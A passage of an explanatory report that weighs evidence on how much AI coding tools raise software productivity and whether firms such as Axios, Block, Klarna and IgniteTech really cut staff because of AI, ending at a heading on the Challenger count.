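The same developers' output could support very different staffing forecasts, depending on how an executive measures it. Counting pull requests would suggest that AI had more than doubled output, while counting releases would suggest a gain of 30%.

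Of these measures, releases are the closest to what a client pays for, because they are finished versions that people can use. But a release with ten new features counts the same as a release with one, so the real gain could be more than 30%. The study also covers mostly public code and excludes software that companies commission for internal use, which is a large part of what a contract firm builds.

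The extra software hasn't attracted extra users, at least at first. Demirer and colleagues also looked at the Apple, Google and Chrome app stores and at SourceForge, an older download site. More new apps appeared on most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any. A contract firm gets paid whether or not anyone uses the program, but clients who get little use out of additional software may not order much more of it, even at half the price.

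### What the AI laboratories measured

Anthropic, which made the model in Spathis's demonstration, has reported some of the largest gains. The LessWrong user wunan pointed out that the company's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median gain of 2x, based on the self-estimates of fewer than 20 heavy users on its staff. METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey Anthropic relied on in its February 2026 risk report provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

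Anthropic's code output is harder to dismiss. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents have therefore more than doubled what a researcher there gets done, although others at METR disagree. In the simplest version of the argument, research output is the amount of code multiplied by the amount of other work, each raised to the power of its share of working time. If coding takes half the time and the other work stays the same, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the research output. If AI writes 1.8 times as many lines as a person would for the same task, the gain falls to about 2.1 times.

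Amdahl's law gives a lower figure. If coding takes half of the time, even instant coding can only double output. Kwa's formula can go above 2 because it assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. That may be reasonable in research, where a team can build three versions of an experiment instead of debating which one to build. But a client who needs a payroll system doesn't need three versions of it, so Amdahl's law probably fits Xogito better.

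From August to October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal records at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other laboratories' models.

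Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of that document, so the disagreement is small.

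The estimate is of how fast models improve, not how much each programmer produces. Research also depends on computing power, so doubling its pace could require researchers to become more than twice as productive. Anthropic is still the best evidence so far that AI can roughly double the pace of demanding technical work. But its staff can use models before the public can, and they don't have to wait for clients to reply.

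### Why developers report larger gains

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question.

Speed and value differ because people choose different tasks when AI makes some of them faster. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days. That is many times faster, but the researcher would never have built the dashboard without AI, and the project may hardly need it. For a contract firm, the value is whatever a client will pay for, so a programmer who uses AI to add a dashboard nobody ordered works faster but brings in no more money.

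Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who like AI may have been more willing to do so.

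In the first trial, developers thought they were producing 1.25 times as much per hour when they were producing 0.84 times as much, about a third less than they believed. If people still overrated AI by the same proportion, a reported 2x would be about 1.3x. This is a rough guide, since the tools are much better now and people have had more practice with them. Looking back, the same respondents put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3x, so by their own account AI was far from doubling their work when Spathis made his forecast.

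Work logs have a similar problem. METR (2026) collected 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. It then had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The staff appeared to be 1.5 to 13 times as fast. The fastest person had more than two agents running on average, while the others rarely ran two at once.

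METR treats those figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain. In a sample of one employee's work, tasks the person wouldn't have done without AI accounted for about 47% of the estimated time. Epoch AI, a research institute, gave the same warning about its estimates of the engineering effort behind OpenAI's Codex, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

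The records also cover only the time people spend with the tool. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with AI, at four times the old speed, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same work would have taken 16 hours of coding and four of meetings, so the total gain is 2.5x. But that figure assumes the researcher does four times as much coding per hour of meetings as before. If a client project still needs an hour of meetings for every hour the coding would have taken without AI, the gain is only 1.6x, and an eight-hour day would consist of about 1.6 hours of coding and 6.4 hours of meetings.

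### What managers report

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 334 product and engineering leaders in the second quarter of 2026. According to McKinsey's *Beyond the copilot*, 25% of respondents at director level or above said that more than a quarter of their teams had at least doubled their productivity. Another 30% said team productivity had fallen.

If exactly a quarter of a firm's teams double their output and the rest don't change, the firm produces only 25% more, so it still needs 160 of its 200 people to do the same work. McKinsey puts the average gain at about 3% for around 80% of engineers and 55% for the top fifth. Those figures imply an overall gain of about 13%, which would let a firm of 200 do the same work with 176 people.

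Even in the most successful organisations, the typical team shrank by 30%, from about ten people to seven. McKinsey also expects spending on AI and the systems around it to reach as much as 20% of existing labour costs. A firm that halved its wage bill and spent that much on AI would save 30% of the original bill rather than 50%.

BCG, another consultancy, surveyed roughly 500 technology chiefs in November 2025 on how much AI had improved productivity among the people who used it most. In BCG's *GenAI in SDLC* (2025), the top tenth reported gains above 30%. About half of those who gave a figure put the gain above 15%, and only 18 of 442 put it above 50%. These figures were the executives' own estimates, and BCG found that fewer than half of firms could measure the effect with confidence.

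Only one executive in BCG's survey reported a productivity loss, compared with 30% of McKinsey's senior respondents. BCG asked only about people who used the tools at least 20 times a day, which may explain much of the difference, because someone whose productivity falls with AI would probably not use it that often.

Both firms sell advice on using AI, so they benefit when clients think they are far behind the leaders. McKinsey values the gap between ordinary engineers and the top fifth at about $0.8 trillion. BCG urges companies to aim for gains of more than 50%, which hardly any of its respondents had reached. The firms therefore have a reason to emphasise the best results, but that doesn't explain why the typical results are so modest.

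Atlassian, which makes software for managing programming work, has an interest in how its own product, Rovo Dev, performs. Its paper *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* compared code repositories that adopted Rovo Dev with similar ones that didn't, in a sample of 3,400. Adopters merged 19% more pull requests a month. Atlassian also estimates, from a survey of more than 6,200 of its own developers, that the tool saves a developer two or three hours a week. Even if all of that time went into finished work, output in a 40-hour week would rise by only 5% to 8%.

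### Where the time goes once code is cheap

Much of the work that AI doesn't remove comes before anyone writes code. Programmers used to fill gaps in a client's request from experience, or ask when something looked odd, but an agent may fill them with plausible guesses. McKinsey warns that one vague requirement can now lead to wrong designs, tests and code before anyone notices, so requirements need to be precise enough for an agent to act on and a reviewer to check. A contract firm therefore needs more time with the client at the start, and the client's staff still take as long as before to decide what they want.

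AI can increase the amount of code that people have to review. A 100-hour project might include 40 hours of coding and ten of review. If AI makes coding four times as fast but produces twice as much code to review, coding falls to ten hours and review rises to 20. The project then takes 80 hours, instead of the 70 it would take if review time stayed the same.

Demirer and colleagues estimate how far extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort at the later stages. On the usual scale, where 0 means that it can't do so at all, they get an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25. In their model, if 1% more code raises output at the next stage by θ%, then A times as much code multiplies that output by

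[θ × A^(−3) + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3).

If θ is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, 2.8 times as much code raises output at the next stage by 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by 26%, so the 2.8-fold increase already provides nearly all the possible gain. Unlimited code could double output at the next stage only if θ were at least 0.875.

The calculation holds human effort at the later stages fixed, which is too pessimistic for a real firm. Xogito could get more of the gain by moving programmers from writing code to reviewing it, but then it couldn't lay those programmers off. To halve its staff, the firm would also need AI to do much of the reviewing and testing.

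BCG found that in November 2025 fewer than 5% of companies had deployed an AI tool for testing and fewer than 10% had one for updating old code, one of the services Xogito offers. Those shares have probably risen, because agents can now write and run tests. Even so, the most successful organisations McKinsey studied had cut the time their developers spent writing code by only about 20%.

The evidence on defects is mixed. McKinsey cites tests by the security company Veracode in which 45% of samples of AI-generated code failed security checks. Somebody therefore has to check such code before it handles payroll data, though the tests don't show that AI is worse than a programmer without a comparable figure for code written by people. GitClear, which analyses code, found a sharp increase in duplicated code in projects where AI assistants were active. Duplication causes few problems at first,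 but when one copy has a fault, somebody has to find and correct all the others.

Leaders in McKinsey's survey said that AI had reduced rework in development by 6.8% on average, with time savings of 11.2%. If they are right, extra repairs aren't cancelling out the time saved. But they may not know yet, because faults in neglected parts of a system can take months to appear. Atlassian believes the quality of the extra work in its comparison is stable, but has no rigorous figures on it.

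In METR's first trial, pull requests were of similar quality with and without AI, and developers spent about as long addressing reviewers' comments. But the developers had checked and cleaned up the model's output before submitting it, which took about 9% of their time. A firm with lower standards could skip that step and look a little faster for a while.

### Amodei's forecast of 90%

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September at the latest. The industry as a whole did not reach that share. Atlassian, in an analysis that includes survey data from March 2026, puts it at nearly 30%. METR estimated in February 2026 that Claude Code, one of many AI coding tools, wrote about 4% of the commits on GitHub.

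He was more accurate about his own company, Anthropic. According to Kwa, AI was already writing most of its code in the last quarter of 2025, when output per contributor was 2.5 times its earlier level, and output has more than tripled since.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of productivity. A programmer who used to write 1,000 lines a week might now write 100, accept 900 from AI and spend the time saved checking AI's code. AI's share is 90%, but the programmer delivers no more than before. Another programmer might still write 1,000 lines and have AI add 9,000. AI's share is also 90%, but the gain could be large or close to nothing, depending on whether anyone needed the extra code.

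The GitHub developers who adopted all three kinds of tools produced 17.3 times as many lines of code as before. If they wrote as many lines themselves as they used to, AI was writing about 94% of their code, more than Amodei had forecast. They published 30% more releases, so a firm of 200 with the same results would need 154 people to publish as many releases as before.

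## What happened at firms that cut their software staff

By late 2026, a few companies had made cuts about as deep as the one Spathis forecast. They are hard to compare because a headline about a company cutting half its staff "because of AI" can describe at least four different decisions:

- A company can eliminate jobs and leave the work to the remaining people and their tools. The payments company Block did this in February 2026.
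- It can replace people with others who have different skills. Many people lose their jobs, but headcount may hardly change. The software company IgniteTech is an extreme example.
- It can shrink by attrition, as the Swedish payments company Klarna did, simply by not hiring when people leave.
- It can cut first, in the hope that AI will soon do the work. The news company Axios shrank its software team months before its managers reported a large gain.

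Spathis was talking about eliminating jobs, whether through layoffs or attrition, on the strength of tools he already had.

### Axios

Axios is the closest match to the forecast. In early 2026 its chief technology officer, Dan Cox, described his team's experience in an article that Axios published about itself. The product and technology team had 90 people almost two years earlier and 63 by the middle of 2025, when the company cut it to 43. Cox wrote that the team had doubled its output in January and would double it again in the month he was writing. Jim VandeHei, the chief executive, added that over two years Axios had halved the team and "easily more than doubled output".

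If so, each person was producing more than four times as much as before, about twice what Spathis needed. That is a large gain to attribute to AI. Even if the tools made some tasks instant, those tasks must previously have taken at least 76% of the team's time.

Cox's main example was a project that one of his best engineers finished in 37 minutes with a team of AI agents. A similar project had taken three weeks a year earlier, so with 40-hour weeks, the new one was nearly 200 times as fast. But the engineer had already built something similar, and Cox presumably chose the example because it was striking.

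It is also unclear what level the team's output doubled from. If each person was producing as much before January as two years earlier, the 43 people were doing 48% of the work of the original 90, and doubling that only brought the team back to 96%. Output would have reached 1.9 times the old level only after the second doubling, which was still a forecast when Cox wrote. VandeHei's claim may rest on better figures, but Axios didn't publish them.

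Axios also did not define output. The definition could make an enormous difference, as it did in the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues. Axios gave no numbers for faults, revenue, spending on AI or how much readers used the new features. The only people vouching for the gain are two executives responsible for the cut. Cox did acknowledge one problem. He thought the bottleneck was now how fast people could absorb change, and he worried that constant updates would tire users and lose their trust.

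Axios cut its team from 63 to 43 about six months before the article, "anticipating this AI shift", but Cox said the dramatic changes had come in the previous few weeks. Axios therefore worked with a smaller team for months before it saw the gain. The 27 people who left earlier can't have lost their work to coding agents either, since the team started shrinking before those agents were widely used. Axios seems to have guessed right about how the tools would develop, but a contract software firm that made the same guess and was wrong for six months would miss client deadlines.

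Axios also had a 12-month backlog of unbuilt software, which its team would clear in three months at four times the old pace. No outside customer had to order or pay for that work. Xogito would have to sell extra work to clients first, and that could get harder if they act like Cox, who no longer signs software contracts for longer than a year because he expects Axios to be able to build the tools itself at almost no cost.

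### Block

Block owns Square, which handles card payments for shops, and the money-transfer service Cash App. On 26 February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would lay off more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees, saying AI tools let a much smaller team do more. Kurtenbach (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Block's shares jumped more than 20% in premarket trading the next day.

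Block had measured a productivity gain before it cut its staff, but the gain was smaller than the cut required. Its finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, said output per engineer had risen 40% since September (Estrada, 2026, *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*). If everybody at Block had improved that much, about 7,100 people could have done the work of 10,000. Getting down to 6,000 takes a gain of 67%, so Block was partly relying on future improvement.

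Dorsey said he and other leaders chose the size of the cut by asking how few people it would take to keep the service running, satisfy regulators and meet the growth targets they had given investors. They went from idea to execution in three weeks. *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process* (Burleigh, 2026) also reports that they kept some spare staff in case they had made mistakes, "which we did", Dorsey said. Ahuja called the cut the result of a two-year journey. But Business Insider interviewed seven employees, and none could say exactly how the transformation would work, according to Josh Bersin's *Is Block’s Decision To Layoff 40% of Its Workforce A Bellwether* (2026).

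By 19 March, three weeks after the layoffs, Block had rehired about four people, one of whom said the layoff had been a clerical error, according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026). That is about one in a thousand of those laid off, but it was too soon for most mistakes to show.

Block has published more about output than Axios has. Dorsey wrote in his letter to shareholders, included in Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), that each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many changes to live code in mid-April as in January. An AI tool called Builderbot was making 15% of these changes, with a person only approving the final step.

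Pull requests in the GitHub study also rose to 2.5 times their earlier level, but releases rose to only 1.3 times theirs. If Block laid off 40% of its engineers, the same share as in the whole company, it would be making 1.5 times as many code changes as in January. But if its finished software per engineer rose only as much as releases did in the GitHub study, it would be finishing 22% less than before. The average number of code changes per engineer would also rise if Block had mostly laid off people who changed little code, even if nobody who stayed got any faster.

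In the first quarter of 2026, Block's rate of incidents after a code change was over 70% lower than a year earlier and over 40% lower than in the previous quarter. Block still had its full staff for nearly two thirds of that quarter, so the smaller team can't explain most of the improvement. But Block says the rate kept improving in the two months after the cut, which at least suggests that quality didn't collapse.

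Block's gross profit (revenue minus direct costs) grew 24% in the last quarter before it announced the cuts, 27% in the first quarter of 2026 and 22% in the third. Much of that profit presumably came from products Block had built with its larger staff, so any harm from building less might take a year or two to appear.

Block's adjusted operating income, which excludes restructuring and some other costs, rose from $480 million to $923 million in the third quarter, according to *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) credits Cash App's lending business with nearly all of the increase, but that probably understates the layoffs' contribution. Block expects the layoffs to save $800 million to $900 million a year, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*.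 That is $200 million to $225 million a quarter, or about half of the increase if the full savings had arrived by then. The layoffs also cost $495 million in restructuring charges, about seven months of savings.

The layoffs saved money, but perhaps not much of it on programmers. Block's spending on product development fell by only 11%, to $636 million in the quarter, according to a Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026). A 40% cut would have brought it down to about $430 million. Other departments may have lost more people than engineering did, or the remaining engineers and their AI tools may cost more per head. Either way, Block's results don't show what happens when a company halves its software budget.

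Ahuja cited gross profit per employee as evidence that AI was behind the cut. It stayed at about $500,000 from 2019 through Block's years of rapid hiring, reached $1 million in 2025, and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if the company met its targets. The cut itself would account for most of that last doubling, because dividing the same profit by 6,000 people instead of 10,000 raises the figure by 67%, even if AI contributes nothing. The earlier rise came while Block, which had 13,000 employees in late 2023, was undoing what Dorsey admits was over-hiring during the pandemic.

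Dorsey had argued for one deep cut, saying that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. On 4 November 2026, Block told more employees it was eliminating their jobs, according to an internal message that Business Insider saw and Baller Alert relayed. The jobs were in customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content. In the message, Block mentioned "better tools" for routine tasks but didn't name AI. It hasn't disclosed how many people are affected.

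### IgniteTech and Monday.com

IgniteTech sells software to large companies. Its chief executive, Eric Vaughan, decided in early 2023 that everyone there had to work with AI, and within about a year the company had replaced nearly 80% of its staff. *This CEO laid off nearly 80% of his staff* (Lichtenberg, 2025) bases that share on headcount figures that Fortune reviewed. In *How Going ‘All In’ on AI Yielded Business Benefits for Software Developer* (Scheier, 2025), Vaughan said that total staff had fallen by about 15%, and that even this "was never our aim".

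The two numbers are compatible. If a firm of 200 did the same, 160 people would leave and 130 would join, so 170 would work there at the end. A headline about the 160 departures could make it seem that Spathis's forecast had come true, but the firm would still have 70 more people than the 100 he expected to need.

IgniteTech is a weak example of AI replacing staff, because other people took over most of the work of those who left. Vaughan says the people who left had refused to make AI central to their jobs. The company then recruited "AI innovation specialists" for finance, marketing, sales, support and engineering. The technical staff resisted most, often because they didn't believe AI could write code as well as they could. They were probably right in 2023, since two years later AI still slowed down the experienced developers in METR's study.

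At IgniteTech, AI most clearly removed work in customer support. The company eliminated many of the jobs that dealt with the simplest problems, then trained many of the employees in those jobs to handle harder ones.

Vaughan says IgniteTech and its sister company, GFI Software, together had more than $2 million in revenue per employee, and that profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation was 75% of revenue in 2024. He gave no comparable figures for 2022, so it is unclear how much of this was new. The company launched two AI products in 2024, and by early 2026 its headcount was growing again. Vaughan told Fortune that he would do it again but doesn't recommend it to others.

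Monday.com, an Israeli project management software company, announced in July 2026 that it would cut about 620 people, or 20% of its staff. Its co-chief executive, Eran Zinman, wrote that the cuts weren't meant "to reduce costs or replace people with AI" (Kovar, 2026, *‘Painful Decision’: Monday.com Cuts 20 Percent Of Workforce*). Monday.com was changing its product from software that helps people manage work to AI agents that do some of it, and it wanted fewer layers of management and more staff working directly with customers. Zinman planned to reinvest most of the savings, and the company would keep hiring in some areas.

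If his account is right, Monday.com made the cut because it wanted different people for a different product, which is closer to what IgniteTech did than to what Spathis forecast. With continued hiring, headcount may also fall by less than 20%.

Monday.com said in the filing that it expected to spend $30 million to $35 million on severance and benefits, or roughly $48,000 to $56,000 a person. At that rate, laying off 100 people would cost Xogito about $5 million, most of a year's revenue if ZoomInfo's estimate of $6.1 million is right. Xogito's people abroad would probably get far less, and contractors perhaps nothing, but the expense helps explain why a small firm would rather wait for people to leave.

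Kovar also spoke to Tyler Manee, whose company, Ability Ops, sets up Monday.com's software for clients. It has 13 employees and depends on client work, so it resembles Xogito more than the companies that made the news do. Manee said his team used to build demonstrations by hand and now produces one in an hour from the transcript of a client call. He didn't think AI could replace his people, because it got them only about 80% of the way and someone still had to make adjustments and teach the client's staff to use the result.

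### Klarna

Klarna, which lets shoppers buy now and pay later, cut its headcount by nearly half, mostly by not hiring. It had 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022, 4,352 a year later and 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to its filing for a share sale, which Banking Dive reported. By November 2025 it had about 2,907, or 47% fewer than in 2022, according to *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay* (Shibu, 2025).

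Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in ITPro's *Klarna has stopped hiring amid its relentless AI efficiency drive* that people stay for about five years, so 20% leave every year. That rate would reduce a staff of 5,527 to 4,422 after one year, 3,537 after two and 2,830 after three, very close to what happened. Klarna therefore shrank about as fast as people left, regardless of what AI could do at the time. At the same rate, Xogito would go from 200 people to 102 in three years.

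Revenue rose 108% over the same three years, so revenue per employee roughly quadrupled. But a payments company's revenue can grow without much extra work, since a larger purchase takes no more staff time than a small one. Fortune (2024) warned that AI's contribution might be overstated, because Klarna was also benefiting from falling interest rates and many technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people in the pandemic.

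Klarna cut its staff to 53% of its earlier size but raised average pay by nearly 60%, partly to share the savings with those who stayed. Its wage bill would therefore have fallen by only about 16%. Xogito might also have to raise pay, because programmers who can do the work of two will expect to earn more and can go to other firms.

In May 2025, a month after the Newsday article, Siemiatkowski said that his cost-cutting in customer service had gone too far. Bloomberg's *Klarna Slows AI-Driven Job Cuts With Call for Real People* (2025) reported that he planned to hire people again so that customers could always reach a human. He said Klarna had given too much weight to cost, and PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* quoted him as saying that "what you end up having is lower quality". Fortune (2025) described the change as a reversal after years of Klarna presenting itself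 as an AI-first company.

Klarna disputes nearly all of the later version of the story, in which it fired 700 people, replaced them with a chatbot and had to take them back. It told Lichtenberg that the 700 worked for outside contractors, who moved them to other clients when Klarna needed about 2,300 agents instead of 3,000. It said the number had since fallen to 2,200, and that the new recruitment was a pilot for which the contractor had rehired two people. Siemiatkowski hoped the pilot would eventually replace the outsourced agents, so Klarna may end up with more employees but no more people answering customers.

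The complaint about quality applies to programmers too, though none of this is about them. A company sees the savings from a cut immediately but may take months to learn that its service has got worse. Klarna had a steady stream of customers who could complain, but a contract firm with twenty or thirty clients might only find out when one doesn't renew.

Klarna's staff seems to have stopped shrinking by 2026. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Klarna Bank have?* estimates 3,078 employees in June, 1.1% more than a year earlier. Revelio makes its own count, so the difference from Klarna's figure of 2,907 isn't evidence of hiring. Klarna's revenue grew 12% in the third quarter and its net loss narrowed, thanks to more payments and slower growth in transaction costs, according to Retail-News' *Payment* (2026). But Klarna missed profit expectations and gave a disappointing outlook, according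 to wallstreetONLINE's *Klarna wächst rasant* (2026). Klarna made a profit of $21 million in 2024, when it employed several hundred more people, so a smaller staff has not been enough to keep it profitable.

### Evidence from many firms

Companies that make the news are probably not representative, since a firm that quietly cut 5% of its staff and then hired again would be unlikely to get coverage. Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion that were testing or using AI agents or other automation. About 80% reported reducing their workforce. Companies with higher returns on the technology were about as likely to have cut staff as those with modest or negative returns.

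Gartner's result is somewhat weaker than its headline conclusion that AI layoffs "do not deliver returns". Four in five companies had made cuts, leaving only about 70 for comparison. Firms in trouble may also cut more often, which would hide some of the benefit of cutting. The executives answered in the third quarter of 2025, before the improvement in coding agents that Cox and Dorsey describe.

The published results also don't distinguish companies that cut 2% of their staff from those that cut half. Most of the cuts were probably small. Helen Poitevin, the Gartner analyst behind the research, called them "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts" in an interview for *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026). She found the largest gains at companies that used AI to make their workers more productive. This is a reason to doubt that layoffs are an easy way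 to raise profit, but it is only indirect evidence about a 50% cut, because few of the companies are likely to have tried one.

A simpler explanation for low returns could be that the technology saves less work than expected. In an IBM survey that Fortune cited in its report on Klarna, only one in four AI projects delivered the promised return. If the technology falls short, a company that has already laid people off still has to get the remaining work done.

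Few former employees were rehired, about four at Block and two at Klarna. A company that regrets a cut may instead hire new people, use contractors or give the work to remaining staff, and rehiring counts would miss all of these.

In customer service departments, layoffs are less common than changes to people's jobs. In another survey, of 321 heads of service and support, Gartner (2026) found that 31% had made AI-related layoffs among frontline staff or planned to by early 2027. But 85% were giving their human agents more responsibilities, so some were evidently in both groups.

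Gartner (2026) predicts that 60% of organisations will have adopted smaller software engineering teams at scale by 2029, up from 15% in 2026. These "tiny teams" typically have four or five members, and some have only two or three. The forecast doesn't necessarily support Spathis, because a company can have smaller teams without having a smaller staff. Xogito could divide 200 people into 20 teams of ten or 40 teams of five, if it had enough projects for 40 teams.

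Gartner analyst Aliyah Camacho thinks demand for software will grow faster than the efficiency gains from AI, so companies will need more engineers. She says that tiny teams are "not a cost optimization tactic". In the earlier arithmetic, her prediction corresponds to a price elasticity of demand above 1, but it covers the whole market rather than contract firms in particular.

Gartner also predicts that by 2028, companies that use AI to do without junior engineers will have depleted their own supply of experienced ones and will have to compete for expensive senior recruits. Cutting staff through attrition makes this shortage more likely than layoffs do. A firm that lays people off can choose to keep some juniors, but one that stops hiring for three years, as Klarna more or less did, has nobody with less than three years at the company.

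## How to tell whether AI caused a job cut

Suppose a client that keeps 20 of Xogito's people busy ends its contract and uses AI to build its software itself. Xogito has no other work for the 20 and lets them go. The client wouldn't have left without AI, so in one sense AI caused the job losses. But Xogito's own AI tools may not have saved it any time, and it would still need all 20 people if the client had stayed.

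Whether AI caused the job cut depends on what you compare it with. The 20 people would still have their jobs if AI didn't exist, but they would lose them anyway if only Xogito went without it. "Caused by AI" can mean at least five different things, and each requires different evidence.

| What "caused by AI" could mean | What to check |
|---|---|
| AI now does the work | Do the remaining staff deliver as much as before, without new contractors or longer hours? |
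| The firm expects AI to do the work later | Did it cut before it had measured a large enough gain? |
| The firm moved money from wages to AI | Did spending on AI rise as the wage bill fell, and could the firm have afforded both? |
| AI weakened demand for what the firm sells | Did orders fall, and do the lost clients now use AI instead? |
| AI is only the stated reason | Did the firm have another reason to cut, such as falling sales, over-hiring or cheaper staff abroad? |

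If Xogito fell to 100 people because it lost clients to AI, it would be doing less work, so Spathis's forecast would be wrong even though the headcount matched it.

It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company cut jobs to pay for AI. Amazon cut thousands of jobs in October 2025 while increasing its investment in AI, as Vanderbilt Law School's *Amazon Lays Off Thousands Amid Boosts in AI Investments* describes. The timing doesn't show that the cuts paid for the investment, since Amazon could probably have afforded it without them. A firm with 200 people might not be able to afford both the investment and its current staff.

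AI washing of layoffs means attributing job cuts to AI when they have other causes. A firm that cuts staff because it hopes AI will do their work isn't AI washing if it admits that this is a hope. It comes close if it claims that the tools already do the work. A firm in Axios's position in mid-2025 might have been tempted to make that claim.

A job cut can also have several causes at once. Suppose AI makes Xogito's staff 25% more productive, while its orders fall 37.5% because clients now use AI to build their own software. If Xogito needed 200 people before, it would need 160 after the productivity gain alone, 125 after the lost orders alone, and 100 after both. Xogito's own AI tools account for 40 of the 100 lost jobs if the productivity gain is counted first, but only 25 if it is counted second, and neither method is more correct. If clients' use of AI counts too, AI accounts for all 100.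 An honest manager with perfect records could therefore put the number of jobs lost to AI at 25, 40 or 100.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to keep quiet

Managers don't always want to be honest about this, and their motives pull in both directions.

The main motive for overstating AI's role is to please investors. A company that attributes job cuts to AI rather than falling sales avoids admitting to a problem and sounds as if it is ahead of its competitors. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) describes companies presenting cuts as part of an AI strategy and often seeing their share price rise as a result, as Block did. Investors have also rewarded AI announcements that weren't about layoffs. Shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose about 600% after it announced a move into AI, according to CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs*.

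But the reward is unreliable. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) cites research in which 56% of companies that announced a smaller headcount saw their shares fall over the following months. That is only slightly more than half, and the problems that led to the cuts could explain the falls. Executives could still have hoped for a reward, because they choose their words before they know how the market will react. A small private firm has no share price to lift, though it may want clients to think it is good at using AI.

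According to *Attention Asymmetry*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged that technology executives often use AI as cover for layoffs they would have made anyway. Altman knows many of these executives, but he also sells AI and presumably doesn't want the public to blame it for unemployment.

A company can attribute job cuts to AI when it is actually moving the work offshore. Qantas, the Australian airline, announced in 2026 that it would cut 850 jobs and send some corporate functions overseas as part of an AI-driven overhaul with the consultancy Accenture. *The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026) reported that the Australian Services Union accused the airline of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs". Both sides could be partly right, since software that standardises a task may also make it easier to move abroad. For a firm like Xogito, with people on four continents,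 the test is whether total headcount fell, including contractors. If 100 people leave in New York and 90 join elsewhere, AI has replaced ten at most.

Companies also have reasons to understate AI's role. Customers may dislike a firm that boasts of replacing people, and staff who see colleagues lose their jobs to a tool may not want to help improve it. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (January 2025) warned that employers' reluctance to admit AI job cuts could defeat New York's plan to collect data on them. If naming AI brings extra legal duties, employers have another reason not to do it.

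A company may link job cuts to AI in one statement and deny a link in another. In early 2024 Carol Tomé, UPS's chief executive, said that new technologies including AI had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the delivery company's 116-year history. A UPS spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers, according to Fortune's *How many workers laid off because of AI* (2024). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in a public memo that the company expected AI to "reduce our total corporate workforce", according to Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026*. But after the October 2025 layoffs, Jassy told investors that the company had cut jobs to strengthen its culture and remove layers of management, not because of AI or to save money, according to Entrepreneur's *AI and Cost-Cutting Lead to the Worst October Layoffs in 22 Years*.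 Jassy's two statements are compatible because the memo was a forecast, but a researcher could use Amazon as an example of a company either overstating or understating AI's role.

Oracle has been more direct. Tech.co reports that the company let about 21,000 employees go in a year and wrote in its annual report that its use of AI had led to "reductions to our workforce". This is stronger evidence than a remark to a journalist because investors can sue over misleading statements in an annual report. But the sentence Tech.co quotes doesn't give a number, so AI could have caused most of the cuts or only a small share of them.

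The best evidence for widespread AI washing is that so few companies can point to a productivity gain from AI. *Attention Asymmetry* cites a National Bureau of Economic Research analysis in which more than 80% of companies reported no measurable gain. If a company has seen no gain, AI can't already have been doing the work of the staff it cut, though the company may have expected AI to take over that work. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data company Lightcast, as saying that her firm wasn't seeing AI replace workers "en masse" in the data. For a single firm, the same article suggests asking whether it can name the work that AI has changed. If it can't, the layoff looks more like ordinary cost-cutting.

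### The Challenger count

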